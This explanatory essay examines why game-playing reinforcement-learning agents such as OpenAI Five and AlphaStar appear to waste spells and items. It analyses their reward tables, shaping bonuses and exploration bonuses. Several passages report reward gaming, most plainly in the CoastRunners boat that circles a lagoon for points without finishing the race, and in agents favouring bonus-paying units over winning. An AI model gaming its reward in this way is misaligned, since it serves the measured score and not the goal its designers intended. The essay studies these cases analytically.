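# Wasted Abilities in Game-Playing AI: Poor Learning or Hidden Objectives?

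## Wasted spells and items in trained game agents, and two ways to read them

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a comparable system called AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Both relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program plays an enormous number of games, receives a numerical reward for certain results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. By 2019 both played better than nearly all humans. Yet people who watched OpenAI Five kept noticing spells that hit nobody and items used up with no visible effect. These are wasted-looking actions, meaning that an observer can see what the agent used up but not what it gained. The agent may have learned badly, or the action may serve an objective that the observer does not see, most likely one that somebody wrote into the reward.

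### What the spectators saw

OpenAI Five played a set of matches in San Francisco on 5 August 2018 against five Dota 2 players from the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally. According to OpenAI (2018), the agents won the first game in under 22 minutes and the second in under 25, compared with about 45 minutes for an even game. They lost the third after the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for them.

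In *OpenAI and the Future of Humanity*, a spectator named Jickling thought that the agents moved around the map much as professional teams do, but their use of items was less like that of professionals. They sometimes placed sentry wards, which reveal nearby invisible enemies, right next to each other when one would have been enough. They used smoke (which hides a group of heroes on the move) and dust (which exposes hidden enemies) at seemingly random times; OpenAI's developers guessed that this had to do with inventory space. One hero acquired a Hand of Midas, which yields gold when activated, but never activated it.

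A reporter at the match had the same impression of the wards, writing in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that the agents often placed them in awkward spots where they were no use, and that OpenAI knew about the weakness. Wards were new to the system because OpenAI had lifted its restriction on them only shortly before the match. Later that month, the agents lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming at The International, the game's annual championship. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) mentions that in this match the agents cast powerful spells at odd times, sometimes with few or no enemies nearby.

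None of these accounts gives a count, so they show that the waste happened but not how often. The habit persisted as the agents got stronger. In April 2019, after a later version had beaten the world champions, a viewer asked nadipity and others from OpenAI in a Reddit Q&A why it would put four wards on the same spot. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's account of the project, notes that the final agent used up resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than humans, who tend to save them in case a better opportunity arises.

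Some actions that look wasteful are useful. Jickling also watched the agents use healing salves in the middle of fights. A salve heals gradually and an enemy hit cancels the remainder, so most of the healing can be lost. In Jickling's judgement, the 50 or so health points gained before the hit made the difference between winning and losing the fight.

### The two games and the two systems

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building called the ancient in each other's base. Each player controls one hero. Heroes cast spells, most of which use mana, a reserve that refills over time. After a cast, the spell is unavailable for a period called its cooldown. Consumables are items that disappear when a player activates them, such as salves, smoke, dust, and wards, which a player plants in the ground. A team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, so most of the map is hidden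 in what players call the fog of war. According to Inverse, wards let a team see areas it otherwise couldn't, and sentry wards also detect invisible units.

A pointless cast therefore uses up some mana and makes the spell unavailable until the cooldown ends. A pointless ward wastes gold and the chance to put it somewhere better. Neither loses a game by itself, which is part of why the question is hard.

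OpenAI Five selected an action for each hero on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, making about 20,000 decisions per game. Hand-written scripts handled a few jobs, including buying items, so only the failure to use that Hand of Midas, and not its purchase, is evidence about what the networks had learned. At The International, the agents lost both their games, to paiN after about 51 minutes and to a team of Chinese stars after 45. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that they kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. After further training, the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games over four days of open online play, though Berner and colleagues counted the many games that humans abandoned as wins. OpenAI ended the training run on 22 April.

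StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands up to hundreds of units. A preliminary version of AlphaStar played against two of the world's top players in January 2019, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the final version played anonymously on the public server, reached the Grandmaster league with each of the game's three races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked humans. Unlike OpenAI Five, which started from random parameters, AlphaStar started by imitating recorded human games. That alone put it above 84% of players. It then went through 44 days of reinforcement learning against a league of other agents. Both systems are now historical and unusually well documented.

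### Policy, reward and action value

At each step the agent is in some situation $s$ and takes some action $a$. Its policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In both systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and OpenAI Five then drew its action at random according to them. The reward is a number that the training program pays at each step, and training aims to increase the discounted total

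$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

in which the factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the post that introduced the system, OpenAI (2018) gave the values it used. With $\gamma$ at 0.998, a reward that is 46 seconds away counts for half as much as one now; raising $\gamma$ to 0.9997 stretched those 46 seconds to five minutes. That matters for anything a player might save for later.

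OpenAI Five learned by self-play, facing its current version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. It learned what worked against those versions, and no human ever punished it for a badly placed ward during training.

The action value $Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward, as measured by $R$, after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. OpenAI Five's network produced action probabilities and a single estimate of how good the overall situation was, but no separate $Q$ value for each possible action. Analysts use $Q$ to judge the agent's actions from outside, though nobody can compute it exactly for most moments of a Dota 2 game.

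### The competence reading and the objective reading

On the competence reading, an action that looks wasted is a mistake caused by imperfect learning, where a better action was available but training had not yet found it or made it reliable.

On the hidden-objective reading, the action serves an objective that the observer hasn't considered. The play may be perfectly good, but the observer is judging it by the wrong objective.

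Reddit users had a brief version of this argument just after the August matches. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, the pseudonymous writer gwern suspected that the agents focused on the early game at the expense of the later game. Another user asked, "Could it not just be optimal play?" Gwern answered that it could be, but that the training method should make long-range planning very hard to learn, so such a flaw was a real possibility. The other user's question suggests that the action might help the agents win in a way the spectator didn't understand. This differs slightly from the objective reading, since "optimal" here presumably means optimal for winning.

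Each reading applies to particular actions rather than to an agent as a whole. The same agent could clump its wards by mistake and cast seemingly wasted spells for a reason. Anyone who adopts the objective reading needs to explain which objective the agent has and how it acquired it, because one can invent an objective to fit any action, even if it is only the objective of taking that action.

### Wasted by whose standard?

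There are three things that "the objective" of a trained agent might mean, and they easily run together.

The designer's aim is what the builders want from the agent. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues described it as maximising the probability of winning against professional human players. By this standard, an action is wasted if it lowers the chance of winning.

The coded reward is the set of numbers that the training program gives the agent. Berner and colleagues say that in practice they maximised a reward function with additional signals, such as characters dying and resources being collected. By this standard, an action is wasted if it lowers the expected reward, whatever it does to the chance of winning. The two standards usually agree, since the team chose signals that good players associate with winning, but they may disagree about a particular spell.

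The learned goal is what the trained agent's behaviour steers towards, and it may differ from both the aim and the coded reward. It is also the hardest of the three to find out. Berner and colleagues remark that it is "often difficult to infer the intentions of an RL agent", and give the example of a hero damaging a tower. The hero may be carrying out a plan to take the tower or just doing the most damage it can in the next few seconds, and the same attacks fit both descriptions. A spell spent on a passing enemy would distract from the first goal but serve the second.

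With the standards separated, the test for an error is short. An action $a$ in situation $s$ is an error relative to the reward $R$ if

$$Q_R(s,a)<\max_{a'}Q_R(s,a'),$$

that is, if its action value under $R$ is below that of the best available action. The size of the gap is the size of the error. If there is no gap there is no error, however silly the action looks. A hero who casts spells at the grass while the enemy ancient is collapsing loses nothing by it.

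An action is an error only relative to some $R$, and much of the disagreement about wasteful agents may come from people assuming different ones. To test an action against the designer's aim, let $R$ be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no discounting, so that $Q_R$ is the probability of winning. For the coded reward, $R$ is whatever reward the program gives the agent. For a learned goal, the analyst first has to hypothesise an $R$ that fits the agent's behaviour, and that hypothesis may be wrong.

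The test evaluates an action based on what the agent could observe at the time, so casting a spell into the fog at a likely hiding place can be the right choice even if it hits nothing. $Q$ also depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent will misuse the spell later anyway, saving it is worth nothing, and casting it now is not an error given how the agent will actually play, though it would be if the agent played perfectly afterwards.

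### One spell at an empty spot

Suppose a hero casts a powerful spell at bare ground with no enemy in sight. In this invented example, which ignores discounting, one time in ten a fight breaks out before the cooldown ends, and having the spell in that fight would raise the team's chance of winning the game from 52% to 55%. The rest of the time, the cast makes no difference.

The cast lowers the probability of winning by $0.1\times 0.03=0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points, so it is a small error when measured against the designer's aim.

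Suppose the coded reward gives 1 for a win and also 0.01 for every cast, perhaps to encourage the agent to try its spells. (OpenAI Five's reward had no such bonus.) Casting the spell right away earns the 0.01 for certain, while holding it for a fight earns the bonus only one time in ten, for an expected 0.001. Casting right away therefore gains 0.009 in expected bonus and loses 0.003 in chance of winning, a net advantage of 0.006, so it is the correct action under the coded reward. A reward that subtracted for mana spent could instead make the same cast a worse error than it is when only winning counts.

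A spell that looks wasted may still serve the goal the agent learned. Suppose that in self-play, an enemy who had just stepped out of sight was nearly always still close by. The agent might then have learned the goal of aiming spells at the place where an enemy disappeared. Against a human opponent who keeps running, such a spell hits nothing. It still fulfills the learned goal, though it can be an error by the standards of both winning and the coded reward. The two readings partly overlap here, because the goal is a product of imperfect training but the agent pursues it competently.

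A spectator sees the same thing in all three cases, a flash on an empty piece of ground.

### Why the diagnosis matters

OpenAI Five's training algorithm made actions more probable when they led to more coded reward than expected, and less probable when they led to less. If a wasted cast is an error relative to the coded reward, more training may remove it, though a gap of 0.003 is a weak signal among 20,000 decisions. If the coded reward favors the cast, more training strengthens the habit, and the remedy is to change the reward. More games of the same kind would not correct a learned goal that agrees with the reward throughout training. The agent would need games in which that goal and the reward favor different actions.

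After the defeats at The International, OpenAI said it thought it needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining scripts. OpenAI was explaining the losses rather than the wasted spells in particular, but its explanation fits the competence reading. In a thread on the same matches, gwern saw "patchy understanding" and inexplicable blind spots. He expected more training to fix some of the problems, but wondered whether new ones would appear in their place.

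There is a little evidence about how more training affected warding. After eight more months, the agent could beat the world champions, yet one of its developers, answering questions alongside nadipity in April 2019, was "pretty sure" that its warding had been much better back in August. This is one person's impression. It counts against the idea that more training fixes every problem, but it does not show that the reward encouraged clumped wards. The same developer listed warding among the things that had gone worse than expected, and suspected that bugs or mistakes by the team had caused some of them. The developer also said that in such a complex project it was very hard to tell whether something was difficult for the AI or the humans had done it wrong.

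## What OpenAI Five's reward charged for a wasted spell or item

If OpenAI Five wasted spells because its reward favoured it, the reward values used in training should show it. OpenAI published those values in an appendix by Berner and colleagues, which lists the events that raised or lowered a hero's reward, with the amount for each. From this table one can estimate how much reward the agent lost for a pointless cast or a badly placed ward, though OpenAI never reported measuring these losses.

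### The reward table

The team wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, relying on its members' familiarity with the game, and made only minor tweaks later. These are the entries that matter most for spells and items:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost ("tier 1") tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
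| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Change in health, from empty to full | 2 | the hero concerned |
| Change in mana, from empty to full | 0.75 | the hero concerned |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | the hero concerned |
| Each unit of gold spent on items without using the courier | 0.0006 | the hero concerned |
| Last hit | −0.16 | the hero concerned |

A last hit is the killing blow on a creep, one of the weak computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base. Its listed reward is −0.16, but a last hit also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and Berner and colleagues put the total at about 0.4. The courier is a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the hero.

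The reward table has no entry for casting a spell, hitting anyone with it, or placing a ward. A ward adds to the reward only through what the team does with the extra sight. Casting a spell does use mana, though, and losing mana lowers the reward.

Spectators were already complaining about wasted spells and wards in August 2018, so it matters whether the same reward weights applied then. OpenAI's June 2018 post linked to a list of the weights, and *Open AI 5*, by the Heidelberg student Kollortz, reproduces some of them. Mana was already weighted at 0.75 and gold at 0.006, and spending gold did not lower the reward. The rewards for winning and for damaging or destroying the enemy ancient total 10 in both sources. Kollortz lists 2.5 for the win, 2.5 for destroying the ancient and 5 for the damage leading up to that, while Berner and colleagues list 5 for the win and 5 for the ancient's health.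 Kollortz lists no bonus for spending gold, but because that list is partial, this doesn't show that the bonus was missing in 2018.

### From the table to what a hero actually received

Before giving the agents these rewards, the program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, to prevent the agents from finding situations in which both teams gain. This hardly changed how much reward a hero lost by wasting a cast, because a wasted cast doesn't affect the enemy team's rewards. But it doubled the difference in reward between winning and losing from 5 to 10, since the winners received 5 and the losers −5.

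The program also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}},$$

where $T$ is the time since the game began. Heroes become so much stronger during a game that the late stages would otherwise have produced most of the reward, and the agent would have learned little about the early ones. After 20 minutes a payment has shrunk to 36% of its listed value and after 40 minutes to 13%. The reward for winning stays at 5, so mana becomes cheaper relative to victory as the game goes on.

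Finally, the program shared rewards among teammates. If $\rho_i$ is a hero's own reward and $\bar\rho$ the team's average, the hero received

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho,$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that OpenAI called team spirit. At 0 each hero works for itself, and at 1 all five share everything equally. Berner and colleagues wanted to end at 1, but found that a lower value gave clearer signals early in training. OpenAI Five went from 0.3 to 1.

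If one hero loses 0.15 and the other four heroes' rewards don't change, averaging reduces that hero's loss to $0.15\,(1-0.8\tau)$, which is 0.114 at the start of training and 0.03 at the end. Averaging leaves the reward for winning at 5 because all five heroes receive it. By the end of training, a hero's individual losses therefore counted for a fifth of their listed value relative to the reward for winning.

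### The price of a wasted spell

A cast that uses 20% of a hero's mana immediately lowers the reward by $0.2\times0.75=0.15$, more than a third of the reward for a last hit. But the reward rises by the same amount as the mana refills. The two changes would cancel if the refill were immediate, so the net penalty comes only from the delay.

Spent mana returns quickly. From late 2018, each point of a hero's intelligence restored 0.05 mana a second, according to Dota 2 Wiki's *Version 7.20*. A hero with 40 points of intelligence and a full reserve of 550 mana (invented but plausible figures) would regain 2 mana a second and replace the 110 mana in 55 seconds. On average, each unit would be missing for about half that time, or roughly 30 seconds.

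How much a 30-second delay costs depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon $H$, the length of one time step divided by $1-\gamma$. A reward $t$ seconds away then has a weight of about $e^{-t/H}$. With a horizon of 360 seconds the net loss is

$$0.15\,(1-e^{-30/360})\approx0.012,$$

or about 3% of a last hit. The decay factor raises this slightly, to 0.015 for a cast at the very start of the game, because the repayment comes half a minute later and the program shrinks it a little more.

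A horizon of 360 seconds is where OpenAI ended with Rerun, a second agent that it trained from scratch in 2019. OpenAI Five itself started with a much shorter horizon and finished with a longer one. Leaving out the decay factor and team spirit, the same cast costs:

| Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | OpenAI Five, start of training | 0.059 |
| 180 seconds | Rerun, start of training | 0.023 |
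| 360 seconds | Rerun, end of training | 0.012 |
| 840 seconds | OpenAI Five, end of training | 0.005 |

With team spirit included, the penalty for OpenAI Five falls from about 0.045 to about 0.001. A brief shortage of mana counts less for an agent that looks further ahead, and even less for a hero that shares its losses with its teammates.

All this assumes the hero had full mana when it cast the spell. A hero at 60% would have kept regaining mana without the cast, so afterward it stays 20% short until the time it would otherwise have been full. If 20% takes a minute to come back, the average delay is two and a half minutes, and the loss at a 360-second horizon rises from 0.012 to 0.051. The loss is smallest when the hero has full mana, because it can't store any more.

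The mana charge also leaves out the main thing a player gives up, having the spell ready. In the earlier invented example, casting at bare ground lowered the chance of winning by 0.3 percentage points. Since the rewards for winning and losing differ by 10, this lowers the expected reward by 0.03 if the game ends immediately. If the game ends ten minutes later, discounting with a horizon of 840 seconds reduces the 0.03 to about 0.015, which is still about fourteen times the mana charge at the end of training.

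With the 60-second horizon used at the start of training, an outcome ten minutes away counts about 1/22,000 as much as an immediate one, so the agent could hardly have learned to save a spell in order to win the game. It would have had to learn from rewards and penalties that came sooner, such as the penalty of 1 for a hero dying in the fight or the reward of 2.25 for destroying a tower.

These amounts in the coded reward slightly discouraged empty casts, so a spell that really achieved nothing was a mistake both for earning reward and for winning. This favours poor learning over a hidden objective as the explanation, at least for casts of this kind.

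Using a spell on a creep can be a good trade under the coded reward. One last hit that the hero would otherwise have missed adds about 0.4, more than the 0.15 lost for the mana, even if none of the mana comes back. A spectator waiting for a fight may see a powerful spell used on creeps as a blunder, and it may be one if a fight follows.

### The price of a wasted ward

A hidden incentive is more plausible for consumables. A script kept each hero stocked with a set of them, buying a replacement whenever the agent used one up. The agent was rewarded for gold when the hero collected it and lost none of that reward when the hero spent it. Buying an item without the courier also earned a small bonus. In theory, an agent could place a ward anywhere, let the script buy another without the courier, and receive the bonus.

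The bonus depends on the item's price. Version 7.22 cut the price of observer and sentry wards from 75 gold to 50, according to Sportskeeda. OpenAI Five played the world champions on version 7.21d, when a ward still cost 75. Sentry wards had cost 100 gold each in version 7.02, according to PC Invasion's *Dota 2 patch 7.02 brings a lot of rebalancing*. The August 2018 match was played on version 7.16, which came between 7.02 and 7.21d. For comparison, heroes started the game with 600 gold from version 7.09 on, according to the Dota 2 Wiki.

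The agent therefore earns $75\times0.0006=0.045$ for buying a replacement ward at 75 gold, about a ninth of the reward for a last hit. Wasting a ward only gets the agent this bonus sooner, because it would otherwise spend the gold on the hero's next item and earn the same bonus then. If the gold had no other use, the bonus would be a real incentive to waste wards.

Suppose the next purchase is three minutes away. With a horizon of 840 seconds and the decay factor included, a reward of 0.045 in three minutes is worth about 0.031 now. Wasting the ward gains the difference, 0.014, but delays the next item. A hero that earns 300 gold a minute needs 15 seconds to make up 75 gold, and it plays those 15 seconds without the item. Since 0.014 is the reward for a little over two gold, wasting the ward lowers the total reward if the delay reduces the hero's income by three gold. This holds at every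 level of team spirit, because the gain and the loss both go to the single hero.

The agent keeps the whole 0.045 as net reward if the game ends before the hero spends its gold, and it gets no bonus if the courier brings the ward. Such a small and unreliable bonus seems unlikely to explain four wards on the same spot, though the calculation can't rule out that it had a small effect on the agent.

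The rebuying script probably mattered more than the bonus. A human who uses a salve too early may have to do without one later. While the script was restocking, OpenAI Five could expect a replacement, so it had less reason to wait for a better moment. Using consumables freely could therefore be sensible, which may partly explain why the final agent held on to them less than humans do. Berner and colleagues suspected that the shaped reward had influenced its style of play, but didn't trace this habit to a cause. The script stopped buying consumables after a certain time in the game, so any wasted after that were not replaced.

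For salves, the health reward also comes in. Berner and colleagues valued a hero at a fraction $x$ of its full health at

$$\frac{x+1-(1-x)^4}{2},$$

which rises steeply when the hero is close to death. With the weight of 2 from the table, a hero with a maximum of 1,000 health earns about 0.18 for going from 100 to 150, but only 0.05 for going from 950 to 1,000. So the coded reward also had something to offer for the mid-fight salves that Jickling thought worthwhile, although the hero loses the payment again if the next hit removes the health.

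### Extra payments that cannot change the best policy

Designers who add payments to a reward risk changing what the agent ought to do. There is a way to avoid this, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to winning. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the program pays the extra amount

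$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The shaping rewards mostly cancel when added together. On the first step the agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$. On the second it receives $\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)$, which discounting multiplies by $\gamma$, so the resulting $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ cancels the $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step. The same happens at every later step. If the potential is zero when the game ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends only on the agent's starting state.

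The same reasoning applies from any point in the game. Every action value in situation $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the gaps between actions don't change and a mistake is still just as large. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make an inferior policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

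OpenAI's mana reward is close to this form. Let the potential be 0.75 times the fraction $m$ of mana that the hero has. The formula gives a reward of $0.75\,(\gamma m'-m)$ at each step, while the program gave $0.75\,(m'-m)$. The difference, $0.75\,(1-\gamma)\,m'$, is a small reward for holding mana. A hero that is short of 20% of its mana for 30 seconds loses about $0.15\times30/360$, or 0.0125, of this reward, which equals the penalty for the wasted spell apart from rounding. Under the exact formula, the mana penalty would have cancelled completely and only the spell's effect on the rest of the game would have counted, whereas OpenAI's version slightly penalizes waste.

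The reward for gold departs much further from the goal of winning, because the hero keeps it to the end. A hero that earns 400 gold a minute for 40 minutes collects a reward of about 41, even after the decay factor, while winning brings 5. The enemies' average is then subtracted, so only a lead in gold counts, but a big lead can still be worth more than winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which uses a similar reward for a simpler strategy game, notes that its agents, like OpenAI Five's, can gain more reward from other good behaviour than from winning.

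Berner and colleagues say that they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantees do not apply. They don't say why, but the rewards for gold and the missing $\gamma$ would each be enough to rule the guarantees out. Another possible reason is that the 1999 guarantee was for a single agent, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out, while a game of Dota 2 has ten heroes. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have also used direct rewards without the guarantee.

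### Signs that reward and winning came apart

Without the guarantee, the reward could have pulled the agent away from winning. One discovery suggests that this happened at least once. Whenever OpenAI changed the game or the network during training, it adapted the existing network instead of starting again, a procedure it called surgery. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero improved the agent, which then won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version.

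These parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. Setting them to zero improved the agent, though nobody knew why, and moving them in other random directions always made it worse. Training should have produced such an easy improvement by itself. Berner and colleagues believe it couldn't because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose.

The sizes of the rewards make this explanation believable. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 55% adds 0.5 to the expected reward for winning, which is easy to miss beside the 41 or so that a hero might collect for gold. But the paper describes no experiment that tests the team's explanation. If it is right, the agent could have had habits that made it lose games but that training barely discouraged, because they hardly changed the coded reward. Wasting spells could be such a habit, and it would serve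 no hidden objective.

The other case is a plain bug that gave the agent a large negative reward for reaching level 25, at the time the highest level a hero could reach. Gaining levels makes a hero stronger, so the reward punished something that helps to win. In June 2018 OpenAI compared a training run of the code that had beaten amateur players with a run in which it had fixed this bug and others. The team remarked that it is evidently possible to beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs".

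In *jsevillamol's shortform*, the forum user jsevillamol saw this bug as a counterexample, though "hardly conclusive", to the idea that small mistakes in a goal grow into large ones under optimisation. The same user suggested distorting a reward on purpose to see how much distortion it takes to break the behaviour. The bug may have been a weaker test than it sounds, because a penalty that seldom applies has little chance to harm an agent's play. OpenAI Five's four recorded games at an internal event that June lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, probably too short for many heroes to reach level 25. The charge for mana, by contrast, applied every time a hero cast a spell.

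## Bonus rewards and win-only rewards

OpenAI Five's reward slightly penalized wasted spells, so it gave the agent no reason to waste them. In some other games, designers rewarded a particular action whether or not it helped to win, which gave agents a reason to use it wastefully. Other designers rewarded only winning, so an agent that was far enough ahead could be wasteful without lowering its reward.

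### Double pay for a disruptor

To keep AlphaStar's training league varied, DeepMind gave each agent a learning objective of its own. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat many rivals and build more of a certain unit as it did so. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, gave an example when he answered questions from the public after the matches against professionals. One agent received 1 for a win, but 2 for a win in which it had built at least one disruptor. (A disruptor is an expensive machine that launches a slow ball of energy, which explodes and can hurt friendly units too.)

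That is a large bonus. Let $p_0$ be the agent's chance of winning without a disruptor and $p_1$ its chance with one. If a loss pays nothing, the agent expects $p_0$ in the first case and $2p_1$ in the second, so it should build the disruptor whenever

$$p_1>\tfrac12\,p_0.$$

If a loss pays 0, an agent that would win 80% of its games without a disruptor earns more reward on average by building one, even if this cuts its chance of winning to 41%. Vinyals didn't say what a loss paid. If it paid −1, as in the final version of AlphaStar, the break-even point is 53%, so the agent could still gain reward by building a disruptor that greatly lowered its chance of winning.

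A spectator who didn't know about the bonus would probably conclude that the agent overrated disruptors. That could be true if only winning counts, but the purchase could still be correct under the coded reward.

The bonus doesn't directly explain why an agent would build many disruptors, though. It rewards building one, and one viewer of the matches against professionals counted 18 in a single game. Vinyals didn't say whether that agent had the bonus, but even if it did, the other 17 brought no extra reward. Perhaps the bonus had made the agent practise with disruptors until it used them well enough for more to be worth building, or perhaps it built too many. Vinyals also said that most agents in the league were rewarded only for winning or losing, so a strange choice of units isn't good evidence that an agent had a bonus of its own.

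In the final version, Vinyals and colleagues used bonuses differently. Before a training game, the agent could draw a strategy from a recorded human game, consisting of the human's build order (the first 20 units and buildings made) and a list of what had appeared over the whole game. The agent earned two bonuses for staying close to this strategy. One depended on how many changes it would take to turn the agent's build order into the human's, and the other on how many entries differed between the agent's list and the human's. Each bonus applied with a probability of 25%.

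An agent rewarded for following a human's strategy might construct a building that had made sense for the human but was useless against its own opponent. In the rated games against people, DeepMind gave the agents no human strategy to follow, but the same networks had trained both with and without one, so some of the learned behavior may have remained.

The bonuses nevertheless seem to have helped the agents win. In a simplified test on one map, adding the human strategies and their rewards raised AlphaStar's Elo rating from 1,400 to 1,540. Under the usual Elo formula, a 140-point lead corresponds to winning about 69% of games. Without the human examples, the agents would hardly ever have found some strategies by chance, because these take thousands of correct steps to produce any benefit. A reward can therefore encourage an agent to construct a pointless building in one game and still make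 it a stronger player overall.

### The boat that never finished

The disruptor bonus required a win, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward did not. The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

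The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Under such a reward, circling can earn more points than finishing the course, because a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly will eventually add up to more than any prize it can collect only once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the course earns 1,000 points in all, and each turn around the lagoon earns 150 points and takes ten seconds. After 70 seconds the circling boat has 1,050 points, and it can continue for as long as the game allows.

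So the circling was not a mistake under the coded reward, or at least it was a better choice than racing. The score penalizes fires and collisions only through the points that the boat misses while they slow it down. OpenAI doesn't report whether a neater driver would have knocked over more targets in the same time. Beating human players by 20% shows that the agent's strategy was good, but not that the agent carried it out as well as possible. One could therefore accept the objective reading of the circling and the competence reading of the crashes.

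### Bonuses for exploring

In many games, an agent that starts by acting at random almost never reaches its first reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers often add a bonus for exploring, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. Such a bonus can produce odd behaviour. In 2018, Burda and colleagues saw agents that got a bonus for reaching rare situations linger beside deadly hazards, which they called "dancing with skulls".

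It is less clear how much these bonuses usually change an agent's play. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Minding Motivation*, using MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. On one map the agent only has to cross an empty room. On others it has to search four connected rooms for a goal, open a red door and then a blue one, or find a key and unlock a door. It receives a reward only when it succeeds, and a larger one if it took fewer steps. The team mostly chose maps that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they had ordinary behaviour to compare with.

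The team tested three bonuses. State Count gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for entering a situation that the agent has visited $N$ times, so the hundredth visit is worth a tenth as much as the first. Max Entropy rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. ICM, a curiosity method, rewards outcomes that an auxiliary network predicts badly. The team also tested a corrected version of each bonus, called GRM, which, like potential-based shaping, comes with a guarantee that the best policy stays the best. Including the agent with no bonus, there were seven variants, and the team trained each one ten times on each of five maps.

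The bonuses often helped. On the smaller key-and-door map, the agents without a bonus learned the task in only eight of ten runs, and the State Count agents learned it fastest. On a larger version, only the State Count agents succeeded, in four of ten runs without the correction and six of ten with it. In the four connected rooms, however, every variant except corrected Max Entropy earned less on average than the agent with no bonus. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suspect that the bonuses distracted the agents from looking for the goal.

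To compare behaviour, they recorded the share of time each trained agent spent on each square and added up the absolute differences from the agent without a bonus. The total is 0 if two agents spend the same share of time on every square and 2 if they have no squares in common. Half the total is the share of time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other.

| Map | State Count | State Count, corrected | Max Entropy | Max Entropy, corrected | ICM | ICM, corrected |
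|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Empty room | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Four rooms | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

These look like big changes in behaviour, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the bonuses alter the final policy by a fair margin. However, two agents that both trained without a bonus would also differ, because training involves chance, and the comparison doesn't include a figure for that difference.

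Chance seems to matter a great deal, judging by the last row. The team adjusted the size of each bonus separately for each map, and for Max Entropy on the map with the red and blue doors they multiplied it by 0.000001. With six possible actions, the bonus is then less than 0.000002 per step, while the reward for success is almost 1. Yet this agent has the highest figure in the table, 0.99. State Count had a multiplier of 1 on the same map, a million times larger, and the lowest figure. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the Max Entropy agent may have learned to avoid the blue door because what happened there was so uncertain. It is hard to see how such a tiny bonus could have taught it that. Luck in training seems a more likely cause, which would make this a case of poor learning that looks like the effect of a bonus.

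The agents without a bonus also wasted steps. In the empty room, they sometimes left the shortest route early, and with the two doors they never settled on an efficient path. On the key-and-door map, the State Count agent's detours may have come from a leftover preference for novelty, but the bonus-free agent took detours there too. The correction didn't establish the cause either, because it guarantees which policy is best but not that an agent will find it. The team also trained for about 2 million steps, while the study it had modelled its experiment on used 40 million.

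### When only winning counts

A designer who is wary of bonuses can reward only the result. AlphaStar's final version did this, apart from its rewards for following human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues gave 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without a discount, so that the reward would match the true goal of winning. The agent had no points to collect along the way instead of trying to win.

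Under such a reward, however, nothing else has a price. Suppose a chess program has a choice between two moves. Both win with probability 0.99, but one of them gives away a knight for nothing. With 1 for a win and 0 for anything else,

$$Q(s,\text{keep the knight})=Q(s,\text{lose the knight})=0.99.$$

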